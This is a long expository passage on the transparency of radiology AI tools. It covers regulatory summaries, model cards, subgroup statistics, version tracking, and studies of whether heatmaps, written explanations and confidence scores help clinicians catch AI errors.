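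In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions. Most AI tools reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Europe has little equivalent to these summaries. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains that EU rules require a public summary only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most AI tools. The EU is building a public register called Eudamed, but *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) reports that it is not yet filled and has little detail on what products do and how makers validated them.

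A model card summarizes the main facts in a few pages. A peer-reviewed study usually gives the fullest account of a single test, but it may concern an older version of the software, and the maker may have paid for it. A radiologist who wants to know whether a fracture detector is meant for a nine-year-old should look in the instructions for use. A purchaser will probably need a study to find out how the detector performed in a hospital with similar patients.

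### From model cards to facts labels

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card for machine learning in general. The proposal was partly a response to companies selling face-recognition systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women, a problem outsiders discovered only after the systems were in use. The card is one or two pages long. Its most distinctive requirement is that developers report performance separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, because a tool could do well in women overall and in older people overall but badly in older women.

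A team at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) adapted the idea for hospitals after an awkward question at a meeting. The team had built a model that predicted which patients would die during their hospital stay, so that doctors could discuss the goals of care with them early, and someone asked whether the hospital could also use it to decide who needed intensive care. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients survived more often because hospitals sent them to intensive care, so using the model to decide who could do without intensive care might have killed some of them.

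Sendak and colleagues proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label, modeled on medicine labels, with sections for directions and warnings. Their example, for a model that predicts sepsis, includes a warning not to use the model in an intensive care unit without further evaluation. They also argue that the area under the curve, a common summary statistic, doesn't help a clinician decide how to act on an alert. It measures how well a model ranks diseased patients above healthy ones across all thresholds, and it ignores how common the disease is. They presented the label as a starting point that still needed rigorous testing.

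Newer templates are more detailed. The current version of DIHI's *Model Facts* (2025) has fields for who carried out external testing, how the hospital will monitor the model and when to update it. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and companies, publishes a longer form, the *Applied Model Card*, which describes a product in a particular clinical use. Anyone can read completed cards in a public registry. CHAI still labels the template a draft, although its *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) reports that 36 health systems and vendors had agreed to move forward with it.

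The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Transparent-AI, a programme for imaging tools only. It asks makers of FDA-cleared tools for facts such as the age range of the training patients and the scanner models used in the standalone test, and posts the answers in a free online directory alongside the instructions for use. If a maker can't answer a question, the directory notes that too. Participation is voluntary. Makers receive a badge on their product's listing for taking part, so the badge is not a mark of quality.

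These documents are useful only if clinicians see them. In the interviews for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), clinicians wanted the information inside the software and available whenever they used it. They also complained about developers' jargon, and participants suggested using statistical terms doctors already know instead, such as "false positives".

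### What each field helps a clinician decide

CHAI's completed example is Aidoc's card *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*, which describes a tool that checks CT scans for bleeding in the head and alerts staff. Aidoc filled in every heading, so the card shows what clinicians can learn from a field and what a completed field can still leave out.

The intended use determines which patients the tool can be used on and what staff may do with the result. Aidoc's tool is only for triage of adults' head CT scans taken without contrast dye, so its intended use excludes scanning a 16-year-old or making a diagnosis from the small preview image in the alert. The card adds technical conditions that radiographers need to know, such as a limit on slice thickness and the exclusion of scans blurred by movement. Purchasers should take the intended use from the regulator's summary or the instructions,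 not from a brochure. AuntMinnie's *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech* reports 15 discrepancies and eight debatable cases in a comparison of marketing material with FDA summaries for 119 devices.

A hospital can use a description of the training data to judge how far its patients and scanners differ from those the developers used, and so how much local testing to do. Aidoc reports training, tuning and validating the model on more than 10,000 scans from 2015 to 2022, and names the world regions and types of hospital that supplied them. It gives no breakdown by scanner or age, so a hospital with an uncommon scanner couldn't tell how many of the scans came from that type of scanner.

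Knowing where a tool was tested helps a hospital judge whether the accuracy figures will hold at its own site. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in breast imaging* (Hickman, Baxter and Gilbert, 2021) gives an example of good reporting. Developers trained a mammography algorithm on images from South Korea, the US and the UK, mostly from GE machines. Researchers then tested it on Swedish images from Hologic machines, where it found 81.9% of cancers at 96.6% specificity. A hospital with Hologic machines learns far more from these details than from the sensitivity alone.

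Aidoc tested its tool on 220 scans from five US sites. The card does not state whether any of those sites also supplied training data. The card gives a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83%, which correspond to correctly classifying 100 of 104 scans with a bleed and 110 of 116 without one. Nearly half the test scans showed a bleed, and 94% of the tool's flags were correct. If only 5% of a hospital's head scans showed a bleed, about half of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

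The reference standard, the source of the ground truth for the test images, determines how much the accuracy figures mean. Koh, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, cite 6% to 85% variation between observers in visual assessments of breast density. A density tool that agrees with one radiologist 90% of the time might agree with another much less often. A purchaser should look for how many experts provided the ground truth, how they settled disagreements, and whether biopsies or later scans confirmed their answers. Aidoc's card refers readers to the FDA summary for these details.

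A department needs to know the tool's threshold for flagging a scan, and ideally its accuracy at one or two other thresholds, to predict how many flags it will get and decide whether to ask for a different setting. Aidoc's card gives no threshold and only one pair of accuracy figures, so a department burdened by false alerts could not use it to work out how many more bleeds a stricter setting would miss.

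Readers can check for specific errors when documentation lists known failures, such as the arterial loops that the Munich tool marked as aneurysms. Under known risks, Aidoc mainly reminds clinicians to view the full images and refers them to its user guide. It lists "None" under known biases, although it states elsewhere on the card that the race of the test patients was unavailable. "None" can therefore mean only that Aidoc knows of no bias, since it could not check for racial bias in that test.

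The version identifies the software that all the other fields describe, in this case ICH-02-RT. If the workstation shows a different version, readers can't assume that the accuracy figures or the list of failures still apply.

### What 38 out of 40 cancers can show

Subgroup results help a hospital decide whether it can use a tool for all its patients or should first test it further on some of them. These results are easy to over-interpret because the subgroups are often small.

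Suppose a mammography tool has 95% sensitivity overall, and its card has a row for women under 50 that also shows 95%, from 38 of 40 cancers. A different 40 cancers would probably have given a somewhat different percentage. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true sensitivities that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's formula for the interval works well with small samples:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

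Here *p* is the observed sensitivity (0.95), *n* is the number of cancers (40) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result runs from about 83% to 99%. (The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would put the upper limit at 102%, which is impossible.)

The tool might therefore miss anywhere from about 1 to 17 of every 100 cancers among younger women. The row can't show whether it works as well for them as for everyone else or worse. If the tool had found 380 of 400 cancers in this group, the interval would have run from about 92% to 97%, and the hospital could rule out a large shortfall.

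A finding of "no significant difference" between groups has the same weakness. According to Aidoc's card, performance did not vary significantly with age, gender or location. But the tool made only ten errors in the whole test (four missed bleeds and six false alarms). With so few errors spread over five hospitals and a wide range of ages, the test could detect only a very large difference.

When a maker gives no subgroup results, the overall figure puts only a loose limit on how badly a tool could do in one group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate the limit by supposing that every missed case belongs to that group:

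lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share of the cases

One widely studied chest X-ray tool averaged 84% sensitivity, and women made up 47% of patients on average. Its sensitivity could in theory be as low as 66% in women, and zero in a group that made up 14% of the cases. These are worst cases, not estimates, calculated on the assumption that each group made up the same share of diseased patients as of all patients.

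Walston and colleagues also estimate that a study of tuberculosis detection would need 139 infected patients of each sex to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points in men and women separately. If a tenth of the people X-rayed had the disease, the study would need to include about 2,800 people. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small.

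### What makers publish

Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, looked for public information on 14 CE-marked radiology products, all in a medium-to-high risk class. They searched the makers' websites, scientific papers with a company author, an independent product directory and the EU register, and tried to answer 55 questions about each product. A full answer earned one point and a partial answer half a point. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum, with a median of 29.1%.

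| Information | Products with at least a partial answer (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Type of image the tool needs | 14 |
| Overall performance | 10 |
| Comparison with human experts | 8 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Performance by demographic group | 5 |
| How people labelled the training images | 3 |
| Scanners that produced the training images | 2 |
| Possible harm from wrong output | 1 |
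| Monitoring for bias | 0 |

Buyers could find out what almost every product did, but seldom which patients or scanners its developers had used. Half the makers gave some warning about where a product might not work. The maker of Transpara, a mammography tool, disclosed that its training images came mostly from Western populations. A hospital in Asia needs to know this before buying, because it might explain weaker results in an Asian setting.

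The scores have limits because one researcher assigned them, spent no more than ten minutes on each maker's website, and gave credit for an answer whether or not it was correct. Fehr and colleagues also counted only public documents, so hospitals that bought the products may have received more documentation.

Published studies of AI radiology products have become more common. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 CE-marked products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the review with 173 products on the market in March 2023 and found none for 34%. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with evidence rose from 39% to 81%, so products that had been on sale for longer accounted for much of the improvement.

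The type of evidence changed less. Only about a quarter of the newer papers measured the software's effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs, rather than just its accuracy. The share independent of the maker was 45%, compared with 49% in the earlier review, a difference that could be due to chance. Walston and colleagues found 545 validation studies of commercial radiology tools, but only 77 reported both the number of patients in a subgroup and the tool's performance in it. Neither newer studies nor those funded by the maker were significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

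FDA summaries also often omit who a device was tested on and how accurate it was. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 95.5% of devices had no published demographic information about the people in their tests. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, three-quarters of them for radiology. Of the summaries, 43.5% reported the patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. An earlier review of devices authorised before 2024 found race or ethnicity in only 3.6%. Only 29.2% of the 2024 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, but this figure somewhat overstates the problem because a tool that measures an organ or sharpens an image may have no sensitivity to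 report.

Evidence about patient outcomes is the rarest kind. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports on an August 2026 study of 1,357 devices. Three of them had been tested for effects on outcomes such as death or readmission. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered prospective trial. The study used database searches to link devices to trials and papers, so it could have missed a trial registered under a different product name.

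### Why makers hold details back

The reason cited most often is intellectual property. A company may fear that a rival could copy its product if it described its data and methods, and even advocates of disclosure accept some limits for this reason. CHAI tells vendors in its slides to share as much as they can without compromising intellectual property, and Mitchell and colleagues say that a model card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

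For most of the fields above, though, the argument is weak. A rival could not rebuild a network from the number of cancers in women under 50 or a list of the normal structures the network flags as fractures. Training data sources are more sensitive, since access to a hospital's images can be a commercial advantage, but a maker could publish the mix of ages and scanners without naming the hospital. The audit by Fehr and colleagues also suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. Both companies had products to protect, but the maker of Vara, a breast-screening tool, published enough to score 60.9%, while another company's lung tool scored 6.4%.

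Sometimes the maker doesn't have the information. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* lists business constraints and the limited detail in datasets from elsewhere among the obstacles for three medical AI tools. According to Aidoc's card, the image files the company receives do not include race or ethnicity. A maker in this position can write "not collected" instead of leaving a blank, and gather the missing details in its next test.

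Fehr and colleagues suspect that makers publish little mainly because the guidelines calling for disclosure were voluntary. They want the law to require specific public disclosures. Makers could reply that they already give regulators and customers more than they post online. That may be enough for a hospital that has signed a contract, but it doesn't help one that is still comparing products, or a researcher who wants to pool subgroup results from several tests.

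Longer documents won't necessarily solve the problem. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that an FDA summary can be full of technical and procedural detail but give outsiders little help in judging whether a device is fair. Aidoc's card has long passages on security standards and quality management but only a few lines of subgroup results, with no separate figures for men and women.

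### When the software changes

Successive versions of one product can each have their own FDA clearance. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 15 October 2026, but *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted about 1,195 after merging entries that appeared to be the same product. A hospital can easily end up with a study of one version and a manual for the next while running a third on its workstations.

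A tool's documentation has to be updated when its software changes. Mitchell and colleagues included the version in their model card partly so that users could match known bugs to the right release. Sendak and colleagues want every user to have access to a record of changes. They also want a hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere to write a new label with its own results.

An update can change which fractures a tool misses without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a maker tests the old and new versions of a fracture detector on the same 250 fractures, and each finds 230, a sensitivity of 92%. The new version might still find 12 fractures that the old one missed and miss 12 that the old one found. Readers who had learned to double-check the scaphoid, where the old version often missed fractures, might now need to double-check the elbow. A useful update note would give the date, what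 the developers changed, any new threshold, results for both versions on the same images, and examples of cases where the two disagree.

In the US, a maker can ask the FDA to approve certain future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. An approved plan lets the maker retrain an algorithm within agreed limits without a new submission each time. Hospitals then can't learn of these updates from new clearances, so the published plan matters more.

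The newest audit of FDA summaries, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026), scored the public descriptions of 34 such plans for radiology tools on a scale from 0 to 8. Scores spanned the full range, with a mean of 5. Most plans covered retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm. The summaries did not describe continuous performance monitoring or how far performance would have to fall before the maker retrained the tool, so a hospital relying on them would know that its tool might change but not what would prompt the change.

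A hospital may also need to know, years later, which version produced a particular result. A draft standard from HL7, which sets rules for exchanging health data, would help. The draft, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, includes an example in which a model card from Aidoc is stored as a document in the health-record system. If each AI result linked to the card for its version, an auditor could tell which version missed a bleed.

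### Tools that draft whole reports

The fields above suit a tool that gives one kind of answer. A vision–language model that drafts chest X-ray reports has to cover dozens of possible findings, so it has no single threshold, and a single sensitivity figure can hide serious failures. Suppose such a tool drafts reports on 2,000 X-rays, of which 20 show a pneumothorax, and fails to mention it in eight of those 20. It has missed 40% of the cases of a potentially dangerous condition, but the omissions affect only 0.4% of all the reports, so they would be hard to notice if the maker published only the share of drafts that radiologists found acceptable.

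Documentation for tools that draft radiology reports should give results for each important finding, with separate figures for findings the draft omitted and findings it included that weren't on the scan. It should also count errors that a detection tool can't make, such as writing "left" for "right" or describing a change since a previous scan when the software never received that scan.

The reference standard also needs more explanation. Similarity to a radiologist's wording is a poor measure of accuracy, because two correct reports can use different words and a missing "no" can reverse a report's meaning. A purchaser should be able to learn who judged the drafts, whether the judges looked at the images, and how they separated harmless errors from dangerous ones.

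The intended use statement should specify which examinations the tool covers and what it receives besides the image. If the tool receives the doctor's request, a mention of suspected pneumonia could influence the draft report. The maker should therefore test the tool with misleading requests as well as accurate ones.

The version of a report-drafting tool is harder to identify because the tool may combine a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) with a prompt (written instructions for structuring the report). A change to either can alter every draft. CHAI's card already has a field for foundation models, which Aidoc marked as not applicable. Makers of report-drafting tools should use that field to give the model's name and exact version, and they should note in the update record when they last changed the prompt.

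## Do explanations and performance figures help clinicians spot AI errors?

Radiologists looking at a flagged X-ray rarely have the tool's documentation open. They see what the software displays with the flag, such as a heatmap, a written reason or a confidence percentage. Makers offer these partly as a safeguard, hoping that readers who can see the basis for an answer will recognise a bad one. As with training, an experiment can test this only if it scores cases where the tool is right separately from those where it is wrong.

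### From feature maps to a coloured patch

Grad-CAM is the most common way to make a heatmap, according to *Clinically Aware Learning*. A typical network has reduced the image to a coarse grid by its last layers. Each square holds numbers for how strongly various learned patterns appear there, and the numbers for one pattern across the grid form a feature map. The chest X-ray network that Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built for *Fool Me Once?* had 1,024 feature maps on a 7-by-7 grid.

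Grad-CAM starts from one possible answer, such as pneumonia, and calculates how much its score would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger. That figure is the pattern's weight. The software then works out the heat in every square:

heat = (weight of pattern 1 × its strength in the square) + (weight of pattern 2 × its strength) + …, or zero if the total is negative

Suppose a hazy texture has a weight of 0.5 and a sharp edge has a weight of −0.2. A square with a haze strength of 3 and an edge strength of 1 gets a heat of 1.3. A square with a haze strength of 0.2 and an edge strength of 4 gets −0.7, so it stays uncoloured. The software then stretches the grid over the X-ray and blends the colours.

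The resulting heatmap is much coarser than it looks. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each of the seven columns covers 5 cm, while a lung nodule measures 3 cm at most, so the smooth edge of a red patch doesn't trace the edge of anything in the patient. Many programs also rescale the colours so that the hottest square is always red, even if the evidence there was weak.

A heatmap can look convincing beside a wrong answer because it shows where the patterns that influenced the model were, not whether they justify the diagnosis. If a model labels a collapsed piece of lung as pneumonia, the heatmap may highlight the same area a radiologist would examine. It also doesn't show which pattern in the highlighted area mattered. If it highlights a pneumothorax, for example, the model could have responded to the air around the lung or to the tube a doctor has already inserted to drain it. Borra, Dey and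 colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe heatmaps as approximations made after the fact and warn of models that are "right for the wrong reason".

### Heatmaps that pointed at the wrong thing

A heatmap should at least reveal when a tool relies on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with deliberately biased AI models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each judged nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic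 obstructive pulmonary disease.

Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the drop, even though some explanations were plainly suspicious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80.

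To catch that error, a clinician had to notice colour on a bone, work out what the network might be responding to, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Radiologists might have done better, since the participants treat hospital patients and do not read images all day. But the experiment shows that displaying evidence of a fault is not enough for clinicians in general to recognise it.

### One piece of feedback at a time

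Rainey and colleagues tested the effect of a heatmap separately from that of the AI's answer. In their study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked at bone X-rays of the arm and hand, first without help, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's answer ("pathology" or "no pathology") and a confidence percentage. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

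| Accuracy | Without AI | After heatmap | After verdict and confidence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| Everyone, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 |
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

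When the AI was right, participants' accuracy improved only after they saw its verdict. The heatmap alone did not improve accuracy, and it significantly lowered accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality. The verdict may not account for all of the later gain, because participants saw the heatmaps one image at a time but got the verdict after viewing the complete examination.

The confidence percentage was a poor guide to errors. On one examination with an abnormality, the network gave a wrong verdict with 99.3% confidence. Participants did sense that the tool was unreliable, since their average trust fell by 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 5 in both groups, but they could not tell from general distrust which verdicts to reject.

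The losses under wrong advice were not statistically significant, so they are less certain than the gains under correct advice. The difference between students and qualified staff was not significant either. Each participant saw only three examinations, and more than two in five used a phone.

### A good explanation for a bad answer

Kayser and colleagues went further by grading the explanations as well as the answers. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays on which an AI suggested one finding, and the suggestion was right 70% of the time. For 20 X-rays there was no explanation. The others came in sets of 20 with a heatmap, with a written reason or with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which gives four combinations:

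| | AI's answer is wrong | AI's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation rated low** | Reader has a reason to reject the answer | Reader may reject a correct answer |
| **Explanation rated high** | Reader may accept a wrong answer | Reader has a reason to accept the answer |

Averaged over all 80 X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the written explanation for a wrong answer was rated high, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

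The participants liked the text best. They judged the version with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the version with text, although the same network produced both sets of answers. A hospital that chose between displays based on staff preference might therefore pick the riskier one. Research on trust calls for the same caution, because more trust is an improvement only where the tool is reliable. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven imaging studies.

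Written explanations will become more common as vision–language models spread, and their format seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, researchers randomly assigned 101 physicians to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 advice, including its errors. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that a step-by-step rationale led to the best overall accuracy, ahead of a bare diagnosis or a list of five possibilities. Step-by-step text may give doctors more claims to check against the image. But overall accuracy can rise because doctors accept more correct advice, even if they are no better at catching mistakes.

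### Mammograms, boxes and look-alikes

Heatmaps did better in a 2026 experiment in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with an AI's BI-RADS recommendation, then with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. Filippo Pesapane's team had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category.

When the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before forming an opinion, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they saw it after a first reading, they wrongly revised that reading in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The two least experienced readers improved most with heatmaps, and their error rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI's advice came first. The most experienced pair still went wrong in about one in six altered cases. Pesapane's warning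 that a confident algorithm can make an error "more persuasive" was about the advice, not the heatmaps.

However, the heatmap session always came last, so the radiologists had already seen each mammogram twice and had more practice with the tool. The researchers also created the errors artificially by changing the tool's recommendation. If the heatmap still came from the original network, it would have reflected the original answer. When the tool makes a real mistake, the heatmap usually reflects the same mistaken calculation, which may make the error harder to spot.

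Other results suggest that heatmaps offer limited protection against AI errors. The simulated AI in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also displayed a heatmap, pictured in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, but radiologists were still far less accurate when its suggestion was wrong. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the systematic review that describes this study, rated only 15.7% of its included studies as having a low risk of bias.

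*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a clearer benefit. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, and those who received explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those who saw the AI's output alone. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. A reader can inspect a marked spot and decide that nothing is there, but the tool usually doesn't mark a lesion it has overlooked.

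An experiment with 220 American doctors, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's suggestions on chest X-rays. Some doctors saw a box around the area the suggestion was based on, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's image. When the suggestion was correct, the doctors with boxes were right 92.8% of the time and those with comparison images 85.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

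Doctors also spent less time on advice that came with a box, and agreed with it faster whether or not it was correct. The boxes therefore made the AI's advice easier to use without making its mistakes easier to catch. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

### Error rates, confidence scores and model cards

Even if a heatmap does not show which of an AI tool's answers are wrong, knowing how often and where the tool fails might help radiologists spot its errors. Hardly anyone has tested this, and no published experiment appears to have compared how radiologists handle a tool's mistakes with and without a model card.

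In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), twenty radiologists from seven Dutch hospitals received a tutorial on a lung nodule tool, with examples of a clear cancer, a false alarm and a missed nodule. Half also answered questions about the tool's abilities and got feedback. The radiologists then read seven CT scans, first alone and then with the tool, which showed a predictive value for every nodule.

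Participants' understanding of the tool improved after both versions of the tutorial. But neither the extra questions nor an explanation based on each nodule's size and shape significantly affected how often they changed their assessments. Across 140 readings, they changed the number of nodules 27 times, the estimated chance of cancer 32 times and the follow-up advice 12 times. All 20 had a tutorial and saw predictive values, so the experiment cannot show the effect of either compared with going without it.

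The display also shows how a confidence label can mislead. When the tool classed a nodule as malignant with "high" confidence, the positive predictive value was 0.38, so 62 of every 100 such nodules would be benign. "High" meant only that this value was higher than the tool's usual 0.25 or 0.30. A radiologist who read only the label could easily mistake a probable false alarm for a probable cancer.

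Numerical risk estimates from AI can also mislead clinicians. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents sometimes put a breast finding in the right BI-RADS category even though the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still chose the management that matched the wrong estimate.

A general accuracy figure helps readers even less in spotting errors, because it gives them no reason to doubt one result more than another. All the radiologists in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues learned before each AI session that the tool's area under the curve was above 0.85. This was true, but they still followed many of its planted errors. Vicente and Matute's students became warier after reading an error rate, but their task was easy to do unaided.

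In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, one group saw the algorithm's performance figures, but all the advice in the experiment was correct. The experiment could therefore test whether the figures encouraged people to accept correct advice, but not whether they helped people reject incorrect advice.

### When the AI's answer stays on file

Radiologists may also follow a tool against their own judgement because they worry about how a disagreement would look later. To test this, Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists before some sessions that the AI's result would be saved, and before another that it would be deleted. The AI's output was the same each time, except that in the last session a box marked any suspicious area.

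| Error by the radiologist | No AI | Result deleted | Result kept | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the AI had called normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Ordered a CT for a healthy patient whom the AI had called abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Radiologists made more mistakes of both kinds when they believed the AI result would be kept in the patient's file, though only the increase in unnecessary CTs was statistically significant. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told The Brown Daily Herald that if a radiologist wrongly disagrees with the AI even once and the file records it, it "can be used against you".

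The effect was much smaller than that of the wrong advice itself. The researchers analysed 40 readings, with five radiologists each reading eight false alarms, so the gap between 80.5% and 86.0% amounts to about two decisions. The study involved no patient or lawsuit, and real legal risk might influence radiologists more strongly.

A hospital needs the AI's results for later audits, so deleting them would be a poor remedy. It could instead store the radiologist's first opinion and a brief reason for any disagreement next to each result. A later reviewer would then see a considered judgement instead of an unexplained disagreement. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would make radiologists more willing to disagree with the AI.

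The box appeared to reduce missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the AI had called these X-rays normal and so marked nothing on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so familiarity with the X-rays may also explain the improvement.

### Which information helped, and whom

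Displays that marked a specific location helped readers most. A radiologist can compare a marked spot with the image and dismiss it if it is wrong. A confidence score of 99.3% can't be checked this way, and a fluent written explanation can describe real features of the image but draw the wrong conclusion from them. However, in interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists could use highlighted lesions to verify each one, but not to judge how the tool had combined them into a cancer stage.

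Less experienced readers often have the most to gain from AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which annotated advice significantly improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine doctors but helped radiologists only slightly. However, readers can check a marked spot only if they can recognise what is there. The Milan juniors were already breast radiologists, while Rainey's students were still learning to read bone X-rays and lost accuracy when they saw a heatmap.

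Whether explanations help on balance depends on how often good ones accompany correct answers and poor ones accompany wrong answers. When Kayser's participants saw a heatmap and text together, they gained 4.3 points if explanation and answer matched in this way and lost 3.9 points if they did not. At those rates, the gains outweigh the losses when the two match in more than about 48% of cases. An accurate tool with sound explanations should easily exceed that. But if its rare mistakes came with equally good explanations, they could do more harm than they would with no explanation, and a study that reported only average accuracy would not show this.

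For the fracture detector, a more promising display would mark the suspected break and add a warning based on the tool's documented failures, such as "often marks growth plates here in patients under 16". The clinician would then know where to look and which harmless structure to rule out. This display would not help with fractures the tool leaves unmarked.

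## How should a research student document an imaging algorithm?

A display can only warn that a tool often marks growth plates by mistake if its developers recorded that failure. When an algorithm starts as a student's project, the student has to begin that record, because later users have no other way to learn which images the team used, who labelled them or why the team chose one version of the network over another. Chest imaging research from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic shows what can happen without such a record.

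### What missing documentation cost

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed new models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 319 relevant papers but could review only 61 in detail. Of the rest, 215 described neural networks without enough information for anyone to reproduce them. Among these, 132 did not adequately explain how the researchers had chosen the final model, 125 how they had prepared the images, and 105 how they had trained the network.

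Several of the rejected papers had appeared in leading journals, and Roberts and colleagues stress that failing the screen did not necessarily mean a paper was poor. Some of these models may have worked, but nobody could confirm that from the papers.

None of the models in the remaining 61 papers was fit for clinical use either. These papers described their methods well enough for reviewers to identify the faults, many of which were in the data.

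### How merged datasets produced good scores

Many teams took their COVID-19 images from one public collection and their other images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical such dataset. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the "L" or "R" that marks the patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

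A network trained on these images can score well by recognising the source of each image instead of the disease, which researchers call shortcut learning. The usual test does not reveal this, because its images come from the same two collections. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks that did very well on that test but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

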